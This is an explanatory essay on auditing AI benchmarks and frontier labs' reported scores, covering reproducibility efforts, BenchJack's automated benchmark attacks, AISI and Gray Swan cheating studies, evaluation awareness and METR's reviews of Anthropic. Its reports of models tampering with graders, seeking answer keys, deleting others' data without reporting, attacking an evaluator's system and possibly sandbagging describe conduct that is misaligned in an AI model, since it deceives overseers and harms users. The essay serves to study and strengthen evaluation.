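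People who cite a paper also may not know about its problems. Nearly 14,000 publications cite Doc2Vec, a method for turning documents into lists of numbers, although one of its two inventors has said publicly that the other's results could not be reproduced. A reader would have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

Award-winning critiques show that criticism can be rewarded, but not how often, because successful critiques are the easiest to find. A critique that reviewers rejected may never appear anywhere, and nobody can count the audits that people decided not to begin.

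### What a check costs

SAI, a company co-founded by University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan, uses AI agents to review research. In July 2026 it published estimates of the cost of rerunning experiments, after examining all 168 papers that ICML 2026 had chosen for talks from 23,918 submissions. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese press account, reports that fully rerunning one of these papers would cost a median of about $8,900 at Google Cloud's public prices. The cost would exceed $100,000 for 17 of 105 papers and reach nearly $2.2 million for the most expensive.

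Many audits take far fewer resources than rerunning everything. Gururangan and colleagues exposed the cue in SNLI with an off-the-shelf text classifier, and someone can find an answer file by reading code. A rerun is also a poor way to look for an unintended cue, because the cue will usually produce the same high score again.

SAI's agents reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in only eight. 机器之心 gives these counts out of 105 papers, while 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, gives them out of the 92 papers that made at least five checkable claims. Either way, fewer than one paper in ten passed 80%. The other papers were not necessarily wrong. Files were missing, software had changed, and four papers relied on models that had since gone offline. When SAI left out experiments that had not run, had stopped early or had needed too much hardware, the median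 share of claims reproduced rose from 28–30% to 42–50%. SAI also has an interest in showing that ordinary reviewing misses a lot, because it sells reviews.

One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the method had trained 6.31% of the parameters in the released model. The discrepancy was easy to find because the team had published the model. Openness therefore increases a team's chance of being caught, since nobody could make a comparable check on another 64 of the 168 papers, which had no public code.

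Benchmark makers can also make checking harder by leaving out details. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, scored well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their testing procedures. Four papers on older kinds of benchmark averaged 0.66, and eight on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38. None of the eight disclosed what it had cost to run the models, so a would-be auditor couldn't estimate the cost of repeating the tests. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, so the exact averages are uncertain, but whether a paper reports costs depends little on the scorer's judgement.

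AI reviewers are reducing the effort needed for checks that consist mainly of reading. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had a language model compare papers with their code, which volunteer reviewers rarely have time to do. They randomly sampled 100 experimental papers from NeurIPS, another of the largest conferences. The system flagged 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers that had code, with a median of seven per paper. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged two wrong and another ten trivial. The study did not measure how many problems the system missed.

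The cost of finding errors has fallen quickly in at least one other field. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well language models find errors in studies that evaluate government policies. The lowest cost of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. The academic in the invented example would break even if the audit cost slightly less than a third as much. But cheaper reading doesn't reduce the cost of new brain recordings or X-rays.

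### Prizes for reproducing results

The longest-running attempt to reward checking is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge. Joelle Pineau started it in 2018, inviting people to try to reproduce a published paper of their choice. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, the early editions were mainly useful for teaching, and the University of Amsterdam built a course around them. The organisers say that reproductions earn little reward under the field's usual standard of novelty, because they introduce no new design and beat no record. They have tried to compensate by offering better places to publish, moving to the journal TMLR in 2023 and holding their own conference in 2025.

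In 2026 the challenge became an official track at NeurIPS. MLRC (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, while NeurIPS accepted 88 for a separate track that presents work from journals. Iversen and colleagues won the best paper award for their audit of code. Most of the other papers each re-examine a single method, and in two cases a pair of papers re-examines the same method.

The new track has limits for auditing winners. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes it as an experiment and requires TMLR to have accepted each paper first. The papers don't appear in the conference's own proceedings, so they may count for less with employers. They must also examine work that leading conferences or journals have published since 2025. That excludes old benchmarks such as GTZAN and seems to exclude winners such as OB-1 that appear only on a leaderboard or in a company's announcement. But the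 organisers do invite studies that test a claim on new data, which can expose a cue that a simple rerun would miss.

Hugging Face tried a much larger and quicker approach that summer. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people used coding agents for 19 days to check claims from 2,226 papers accepted at ICML 2026. They produced 6,816 records of their attempts. An automated judge found at least one confirmed claim in 51% of the papers and at least one refuted or disputed claim in 23%. It counted 266 papers as fully reproduced.

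The event shows that many people will do such work for very little money. Hugging Face offered $4,000 in computing credits as prizes, less than half of SAI's estimate of the median cost of fully rerunning a single paper. The prizes come to about 59 cents per record, though 750 participants also received credits to run their experiments. The results are less reliable than those of a careful audit. Independent teams disagreed about 242 papers, and some tests were smaller than the original experiments. The results are best used to decide which papers to examine more closely.

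### The proposal for a refutations track

Schaeffer and colleagues wanted more than reproductions, because a result can be reproducible and still not support the claim people attach to it. They proposed that the large conferences set up a "Refutations and Critiques" track with the same standing as their main one. Reviewers would judge a critique partly by how influential the criticised work was, and would reject quibbles over minor details. The people criticised would take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper. Reviewers could also drop the usual anonymity rule, which is hard to follow when the evidence includes a public exchange about someone's code.

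They answer three objections. The first is that important critiques already get published, as the award for the reinforcement learning paper shows. They reply that critics succeed less often than they should, though their evidence is anecdotal. The second is that the track would attract petty or hostile submissions, especially against famous papers. The rules are meant to prevent this, but whether they would work is hard to predict without a trial, and the team suggests starting with one. The third is that a refutation can itself be mistaken, as happened with "Ensemble Everything Everywhere". This is more a reason for careful review than a reason to reject the track, since critics already publish on social media without review.

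Schaeffer and colleagues presented the proposal at NeurIPS in 2025. By early December 2026, no major conference appears to have adopted a track of that name. Their sample submission was a critique disputing a paper that ICLR had selected for a talk. "Min-p, Max Exaggeration", by three of the same researchers, is very probably the same work. It examines a method for choosing each next word in a language model's output. TMLR accepted it, and the reproducibility challenge gave it an Outstanding Paper award in 2026. This supports the objection that good critiques can get published without a new track, although these three researchers are unusually experienced critics.

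NeurIPS also has a track that accepts audits. It created the track in 2021 for work on datasets and benchmarks, which it thought researchers had too little incentive to do, and Schaeffer and colleagues took this track as their model. For 2026 NeurIPS renamed it the Evaluations and Datasets Track and explicitly invited studies of how benchmarks fail and audits of earlier evaluations. Submissions don't have to introduce a new model or beat an old one. In separate guidance, NeurIPS welcomes negative results that are thorough and bring new insight.

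This track is better than the reproducibility track for someone who has found an unintended cue, because it publishes papers in the main proceedings and its call doesn't exclude old benchmarks. But it doesn't formally link an audit to the paper it criticises, and auditors compete for places with people presenting new datasets. Inviting critiques also isn't enough to change the field's habits. As early as 2018, the NeurIPS workshop *Critiquing and Correcting Trends in Machine Learning* called for critical papers on common practices and aimed to record which practices researchers should stop accepting. The renamed track's success will depend on how many audits it publishes and whether reviewers of later papers expect the winners to have read them.

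## Auditing a benchmark before results are announced

Researchers found GTZAN's faults, the tag on the horse photographs and the copied SWE-bench fixes after scores that depended on them had been published. Benchmark makers can look for such flaws earlier, when a repair takes some work but does not invalidate any published results. They are also better placed than later auditors because they have the answers, the grading code and control over the machines that run the tests.

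### Trying to score without solving anything

Makers of an agent benchmark can test it by attacking it, much as a company might hire someone to break into its own network. The attack has three steps:

1. Map everything the tested system can reach, including files, websites and permissions, and every point at which its output enters the harness.
2. Look within that reach for answers, for the grading program, and for any file from which the harness reads the score.
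3. Try to get a high score without doing the tasks, using only the information and actions available to an agent in a normal run.

The third step shows which weaknesses matter. Internet access, for example, does no harm if nothing online helps with the tasks. The step is limited to a normal run because anyone could get a perfect score by rewriting the harness beforehand, and that wouldn't reveal a flaw in the benchmark.

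A version that takes very little work is to run an agent that returns empty answers. If it scores above zero on any task, the grader is faulty. This is one of 30 checks that *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* recommends before release. The paper's AI system, BenchJack, carries out all three steps automatically. Its developers reviewed past cases of reward hacking and sorted the causes into eight classes. The last column of the table shows how many of the ten benchmarks they attacked had a major flaw of each class, and four of the benchmarks had two major flaws.

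| Class of flaw | What is wrong | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share an environment, so the agent can interfere with the grading | 4 |
| Answers within reach | The agent can read the reference answers | 2 |
| Unsafe input handling | The grader runs text from the agent as if it were code | 2 |
| Persuadable judge | A language model does the grading and may obey instructions in the answer | 0 |
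| Loose matching | The grader accepts a wrong answer that happens to contain the right words | 1 |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | An agent can meet the scoring condition without meeting the goal | 1 |
| Misplaced trust | The harness takes the result from something the agent could have written | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require | 0 |

BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. It stayed below 90% on the tenth, AgentBench, which mixes very different tasks. The total of 219 flaws is a poor measure of how exposed the benchmarks were, because most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, and a single flaw that affects every task is enough to fake the whole score.

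These attacks don't show that any ranked system cheated. BenchJack could pass nearly all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified by cheating, yet CAISI found only a handful of cheating runs when it searched its own transcripts for that benchmark. BenchJack was instructed to attack the benchmark and could study the harness first, while an ordinary agent is instructed to fix a bug. Benchmark makers still have good reason to close the loopholes, because newer agents have used some that older ones didn't.

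### Repairs that hold and repairs that don't

BenchJack's developers also had a second AI agent repair the benchmarks after seeing each attack. The original attacks almost always failed on the repaired versions, but when BenchJack examined those versions, it often found a new attack that worked. Only four of the repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half.

The team continued with those four, AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro. After three rounds of attack and repair, fewer than 10% of the tasks on each were still exploitable, and none on WebArena or OSWorld. Other benchmarks may not improve as much, because the team picked these four for having responded well to the first repair. Attacks that BenchJack didn't find may also remain, even on WebArena and OSWorld. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did both the attacking and the repairing, so it may have missed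 the same flaws in both roles.

The repairs failed mainly on benchmarks with a risky basic design, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process. Adding checks doesn't separate the two, and moving the grader out of that process means rebuilding part of the benchmark, which is much easier before anyone has published scores on it.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

A benchmark that nobody can game may still be a bad test if it rejects correct answers. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers both problems. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), the checklist's makers drew on their own experience, good practice in existing benchmarks, known failures, and standard advice on particular scoring methods.

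The checklist has three parts. The first, task validity, covers whether the task is solvable and requires the ability in question. The second, outcome validity, covers whether the score correctly reflects success or failure. The third covers what the benchmark's makers should report. BenchJack's 30 checks concentrate on outcome validity, mostly on ways to get a score that is too high.

A benchmark's tests can pass wrong solutions or fail right ones, and people easily confuse the two errors. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* cites OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified as evidence that wrong solutions could pass the benchmark's tests, but most of the faults that audit found made right solutions fail. Unintended cues in the questions are a separate problem. None of BenchJack's eight classes covers them, so benchmark makers still need partial-input baselines to find them.

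*Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes how one team applied the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to a benchmark in which agents try to improve published scientific models. The team first ran a pilot on unmodified research code, which exposed shortcuts. It then kept the agents away from the test data and had a separate agent calculate the scores. Going through the checklist also led the team to state what was missing, mainly a comparison with human researchers.

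### Defects in a carefully reviewed benchmark

Terminal-Bench 2.0 was carefully checked before release. Human reviewers spent an average of three hours on each of its 89 tasks, language models helped with the checking, and an AI agent tried to cheat on every task. Users still filed more than 50 reports of defective tasks within months.

Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, describe an audit that combined these reports with transcripts and AI reviewers. It found defects in 28 tasks, which the maintainers repaired in version 2.1. Some tasks had more than one kind:

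- In 16 tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed.
- In 12 tasks, something outside the benchmark had changed since its release, such as a software package or a website.
- In eight tasks, the limits on time, memory or other resources were too tight for a correct solution to run reliably.

No review before release could have found the second kind of problem, but according to the study's list, only eight tasks had that problem alone. The other 20 flawed tasks, or 22% of the benchmark, had a defect that was probably there from the start.

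Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from a company that develops coding models, describes one such defect in a programming task. The tests failed any solution that left a second file in the folder, although the instructions allowed agents to compile their program there. After the maintainers repaired the tests, the share of attempts that passed rose from 5% to 80%. Repairing another task lowered its pass rate from 53% to 37%, because a faulty setup had left the grader without the right answer to compare against and it had been accepting bad work.

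Someone who finds a mismatch between the instructions and the tests can change either one. In its own corrected version, published earlier, Z.ai rewrote the instructions to state what the tests checked for. Version 2.1 more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution. This seems better when the original instructions were reasonable, because telling the agent what the tests check for can give away part of the solution.

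Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that the biggest gain, 12.1 points, went to Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code. The average gain, calculated from the changes on individual tasks, was about 4 points, and five tasks account for nearly two thirds of the total change in scores. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower than before. One would expect this pattern if the faulty tests mostly rejected correct answers, since strong agents produce more of them.

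Terminal-Bench was one of the nine benchmarks on which BenchJack got a near-perfect score, so the cheating trials before its release also missed something. This is probably because the agent in those trials attacked one task at a time, while the main weakness was in the environment that all the tasks shared.

### What a stable ranking leaves open

The repairs hardly changed the order of the 19 agents that Buchanan and colleagues ran on both versions. They measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If agent $i$ moves by $d_i$ places and there are no ties, then for $n$ agents

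$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

The Spearman rank correlation was 0.958. With 19 agents, that means the squared changes in rank add up to about 48, so a typical agent moved one or two places. The largest move was three places.

A ranking this stable is good enough to tell a strong agent from a weak one, but not to choose between agents with adjacent ranks or decide which came first. The scores can also be wrong even when the ranking is stable. OpenAI uses such results in safety decisions, where a score that is 12 points too low could make a model look less capable than it is.

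The correlation was also bound to be fairly high, because the two versions share 61 unchanged tasks and the agents ranged from weak to very strong. Recht and colleagues found that the ImageNet ranking held up under a much harder test, in which they replaced every picture.

Two rankings can correlate highly even when one gives a model an unfair advantage. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, graded the work of 14 models on cases the agents could see and on hidden ones. Scores were on average 18 points higher on the visible cases, yet the two rankings had a correlation of 0.96, about the same as for Terminal-Bench. Ranking by the visible cases would have put Gemini 4 Argon fifth instead of eighth, because it had fitted its solutions to those cases much more closely than the other models had.

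Benchmark designers also make choices that affect the ranking but aren't defects. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in the benchmark's standard one. Most of this gap disappeared when Buchanan and colleagues raised the time limit to as much as 32 times the original, so the standard harness had mainly made the model slower. The time limit therefore changed this model's score more than the repairs changed any agent's. Designers can find such effects before release by running a few models at several time limits.

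### Auditing the runs behind a leaderboard

OWE-Bench, which the company Mercor published in November 2026, combines checks before release with an audit of the results. For each of its 26 tasks, the makers told agents to get a high score without doing the intended engineering, and let them see the grader's code. The makers also checked that an empty submission got the lowest score and that the unchanged starting solution got the expected score. Three people had to approve each task. The finished benchmark grades the agent's work offline, using a clean copy of the grader that the agent can't change.

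Cole and colleagues then had language models read all 2,912 runs behind the leaderboard, and people checked every cheating attempt included in the count. They found attempts in 38 runs, or 1.3%. Ten of these were debatable cases in which a model reused public example parts instead of building a general converter. Eight attempts had earned some credit, so the team set those scores to zero. No model's average fell by more than 0.13 points, and no ranks changed.

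These agents had no live internet access and could not reach the grader, so the low rate doesn't mean that agents rarely cheat elsewhere. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that the audit may also have missed attempts. People checked what the AI reviewers found, but not everything the reviewers passed over. The team has released the transcripts and a list of 11 borderline cases it did not count, so others can apply a stricter definition.

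Poolside, by contrast, was using other people's benchmarks. Its May 2026 report says agents could find reference solutions on all four agent benchmarks it used, either in the repository's history or through a web search. Poolside removed the history from the affected benchmarks and offered the fixes to their maintainers. It also used an AI judge to check all its own runs, followed by human review, and found no significant reward hacking. It does not say how many runs were suspicious, so readers can't tell what it considered significant.

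These precautions make Poolside's scores more credible but complicate comparisons with other models, because most of the competitors' scores came from their developers' announcements and not from the repaired benchmarks. Poolside also corrected several faulty tests and gave every Terminal-Bench task three hours and generous computing power. Removing answers can lower a score, while fairer tests and more time can raise it, so the comparisons could be biased in either direction. Poolside's smaller model got 69.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 69.2% for Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3.5. Under these conditions, such a small difference is little evidence that Poolside's model is better.

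### How reliable AI reviewers are

When OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in July, it said that flaws in evaluations had become easier to detect because models can now inspect instructions, tests and transcripts in much greater depth. The low cost of such reviews supports this. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) introduces BenchGuard, an AI reviewer that checked 50 complex bioinformatics tasks for less than $15. That is under 30 cents per task, far less than most people would charge to spend three hours on one.

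The low cost also makes larger reviews possible. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) had Claude review 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Claude reported a major problem in 25.7% of the tasks, ranging from 13% in mathematics benchmarks to 42% in AI safety benchmarks.

Several teams have compared AI reviewers' findings with those of people.

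| AI review | Compared with | Known defects found | Findings confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | The 28 repaired tasks | 71.4% | 57.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 21 problems in the maintainers' repairs | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, 12 benchmarks | Human review of 56 major findings | – | 73% |
| Buchanan and colleagues, Harbor-Index | Human review of 34 tasks | – | 86% |

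In the first row, the reviewer flagged 35 tasks, including 20 of the 28 that were repaired. The AI review had helped to decide which tasks needed repair, so this isn't an independent test. The second row is better evidence because the maintainers had worked without seeing the AI's findings. Its 58.3% is probably too low, because the maintainers' list was incomplete. Wang and colleagues checked 11 findings on tasks outside that list and confirmed eight.

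These error rates move the 25.7% estimate in opposite directions. If only 73% of the flags are right, the estimate falls to about 19%. If the reviewer also misses a third of the defective tasks, it rises to about 28%. The error rates come from a few well-known benchmarks and may differ for the others, but about a quarter is at least plausible.

Checking a benchmark with several models may find more defects than using one. BenchGuard matched 83.3% of the problems that experts had identified in the bioinformatics tasks, while Wang and colleagues report 54.2% for its best single model. The higher figure probably combines several models' findings. However, models can make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

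AI reviewers also miss some kinds of defect more often than others. On Harbor-Index, a collection of tasks from many benchmarks, people found a wrong reference answer, a grader that gave inconsistent results, and a question with two plausible answers, all of which the AI had passed. Cheaper models often disagreed about which Terminal-Bench tasks had been affected by outside changes. Rerunning the reference solution catches these tasks more reliably, because it usually fails when a dependency is broken.

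In OpenAI's own audit, the AI-assisted review identified far fewer overly lenient tests than the human engineers did. This is the most worrying weakness for anyone checking a winner, because an AI reviewer that misses such tests will tend to leave an inflated top score uncorrected.

AI reviewers find more problems when they can read transcripts of model runs as well as the benchmark's files. On eight benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reviewed both ways, the review without transcripts caught on average about half of the major problems that the review with transcripts found. A new benchmark has no transcripts until its makers run models on it, so they need to do trial runs before release. They also need to repeat the review when stronger models appear, because these may find correct solutions that no earlier model had tried and that the tests reject.

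## Who can check a frontier laboratory's scores

When a company launches a frontier model, it usually runs the benchmarks itself. It chooses the tests and the harness, and publishes a table of percentages with the announcement. Other people can audit a public benchmark, but they rarely see the runs behind the company's own scores. Customers still rely on these scores. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which outside benchmark results had become a routine part of choosing a model.

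### What two launches disclosed

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, both companies gave scores on public coding benchmarks and mentioned memorisation in a note. Anthropic said in a footnote that its checks had flagged some of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. Readers would need a list of those problems to recalculate the scores.

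Both companies also reported results on benchmarks that outsiders cannot see. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and did not describe how it had built or checked the benchmark. Anthropic compared Opus 4.7 only with its own previous model on an internal coding test. Cursor likewise reported scores on its own CursorBench when it announced Composer 2.5.

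Without such details, a reader can't tell whether the 4.6-point gap between the two GPT models is due to chance. If the two results were independent, the benchmark would need about 750 tasks for a gap of that size to exceed the usual 95% margin. Fewer might be enough, since both models presumably attempted the same tasks. The choice of harness can make a much larger difference. GPT-5.4's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 differed by 20 points between two harnesses.

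A company can have good reasons to keep a benchmark internal. The questions are less likely to end up in training data, and the tasks may be closer to the work of the company's customers. But outsiders then can't run even the simplest check, such as submitting empty answers.

### What outsiders would need

The methods that exposed earlier flaws need different materials. The last column shows what an outsider can usually get for a closed model, one that people can use but not download.

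| Way of finding a flaw | What an outsider needs | Available for a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Partial-input baseline | The questions and answers | On public benchmarks, but not internal ones |
| Heatmaps | The model's weights | No |
| New questions | Permission to use the model | Yes, but the public version may differ from the one that earned the score |
| Search for test questions in the training data | The training data | No |
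| Reading transcripts | Records of the scored runs, including the model's reasoning | Seldom |
| Inspecting the tests | The tests and grading code | On most public benchmarks, but not internal ones |
| Counting private entries | Records of unreleased versions | Only if the company or the leaderboard's operator discloses them |

Models with downloadable weights are easier to examine, but their developers seldom publish the training data. Outsiders found the GPQA questions in Soofi S's training data because its developers had published it. Ganhotra also cites a comparison by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of the questions in two coding benchmarks with models' training data. The models did between 32% and 62.5% better on the questions that most resembled the data. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic can repeat that comparison on GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.7.

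The main way to check a closed model's score is to write new test questions. This works well, but the new questions must be as difficult as the originals, and the results can't show how the model got its old score.

Outsiders can check much more when someone publishes the runs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used patches that Epoch AI had collected from five models on SWE-bench Verified. Four programmers who maintain three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of those that had passed the tests.

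Some of those rejections reflect the reviewers' taste, so METR also gave the reviewers 47 human patches that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68%. METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68 to correct for this, and the rates were still about 24 points below the benchmark scores. A score of 60% on this benchmark is therefore a poor estimate of how many real bug reports a model can deal with unaided. The models might still be capable of acceptable work, because they had no chance to respond to comments, as a human programmer would.

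### Five models on the UK's cyber tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more access to the models than most outsiders. In an account of a security incident, AISI explains that as a trusted tester it can switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. This matters when testing hacking ability because a refusal would otherwise look like a lack of skill.

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* described how five models behaved on such tests. As in Cybench, each task was to find a hidden flag. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model broke a rule or went outside the task's scope to take a shortcut. A language model reviewed the record of each run. The researchers had refined it to reduce false alarms and measured how often it missed cheating that people had already identified.

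All five frontier models the UK tested tried to cheat in some runs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates over 475 runs for each model.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Chance could move each rate by two or three points in either direction. The gap between the top and bottom rows is therefore probably real, but the order of the three GPT models may not be. AISI saw no clear relation between a model's ability and its rate of cheating, though five models are too few to rule one out. It suspects that training methods matter more.

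AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts to cheat. This is reasonable as long as missed attempts outnumber false alarms. The rates also include failed attempts, so they don't measure how much cheating would have raised a score. AISI has people read the transcripts behind its published capability results, and as far as it knows, no successful cheating remains in those results.

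The study also tried two ways to catch cheating that take fewer resources. The first was to ask the models afterwards, but they did not reliably admit what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. The second was to read the reasoning a model writes while it works. This reasoning often did not mention the cheating, and in some runs a model wrote about whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

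Even AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so it left both models out of that part of the analysis. It did quote the raw reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, which shows that a tester's access can change from one model to the next.

Cheating can also prevent an evaluator from getting a usable result. AISI says cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In one of AISI's own tests, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, which set off a security alert.

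### Much lower rates in December

The newest models did far better in a test that the AI security company Gray Swan published on 1 December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. The test counts it as cheating when an agent tampers with the scorer, or reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or oversteps a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

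OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, compared with 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models with the seven lowest rates were all from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Differences this large are unlikely to be luck, although 25 scenarios cover only a small part of what agents do. They are good evidence that some companies' models cheat much less than others' in these scenarios, but weaker evidence that cheating has declined over time. Astra's 0.8% is not directly comparable with the 12.6% that AISI measured for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the two tests used different tasks and different definitions of cheating. A fair comparison over time would run old and new models from the same company through the same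 scenarios. Even then, a lower rate would have two possible explanations.

### Models that recognise a test

The horse classifier used the source tag the same way whether or not anyone was testing it. A language model can detect signs of testing and change its behaviour in response, so its behaviour in the test may not carry over to ordinary use.

Suppose a model cheats in a share $r$ of the runs that it takes for real work, and never cheats when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share $p$ of the test runs, the evaluator will measure a cheating rate of

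$$(1-p)\,r.$$

Some invented numbers show why a falling rate is hard to interpret.

| | Tests recognised ($p$) | Cheating in real work ($r$) | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0% | 12% | 12% |
| Newer model with better training | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Newer model that recognises tests | 75% | 12% | 3% |

Both of the newer models look four times better than the old one, but only the first has improved.

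XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an AISI test in which the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but they disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated.

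An approach like Pfungst's test with blinders would help. An evaluator could keep the temptation the same and vary the signs that the model is being tested, for example by replacing an invented company with material from real use. But Pfungst could see whether the blinders worked, while an evaluator doesn't know which signs a model is picking up, and AISI's results suggest that the model's written reasoning may not mention them.

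A model can also raise its score by recognising a test, as when Claude Opus 4.6 looked for the answer key to BrowseComp. The answers are online in encrypted form, so the model had to identify the benchmark before it could find and decode them. BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so the model's two successes can add at most 0.16 percentage points to the score of a single run, and they had little effect on the ranking. But the method would work on other benchmarks whose answers are online, and blocking a list of known websites won't stop a model that can find another copy.

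A model may also be wrong about whether it is in a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left Claude connected.

Flaws in tests matter more now than they did for GTZAN or PASCAL VOC because companies use test results to decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe is low partly because its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. If a model recognised tests of dangerous abilities and did worse on purpose, its low scores would look reassuring, and the company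 could release a model that it should have held back.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has had more access to Anthropic than most outsiders, and its reviews show how much that access matters. For its March 2026 review of a report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February risk report. METR had originally found that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

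In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and call their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because its models' capabilities were limited. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, a conclusion that someone with only the public report could not have reached.

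Anthropic had the right to veto or redact this review but removed nothing. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that Anthropic has since given six METR staff access to nearly the same internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic also gave up its veto over publication of the METR staff's risk analysis.

Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information, and used it heavily in November. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic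 risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers can therefore read METR's conclusions but can't fully check the reasons for them, much as they had to trust the ImageNet organisers' account of Baidu's submissions. Much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so another reviewer might well have reached a different conclusion. METR did at least list the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

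Preparing for a review can also expose mistakes. Anthropic was assembling material for METR when it noticed the transcripts that its first search for security incidents had missed.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) doubts that METR, one such evaluator, can restrain the company. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and personal ties that would disqualify a financial auditor. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

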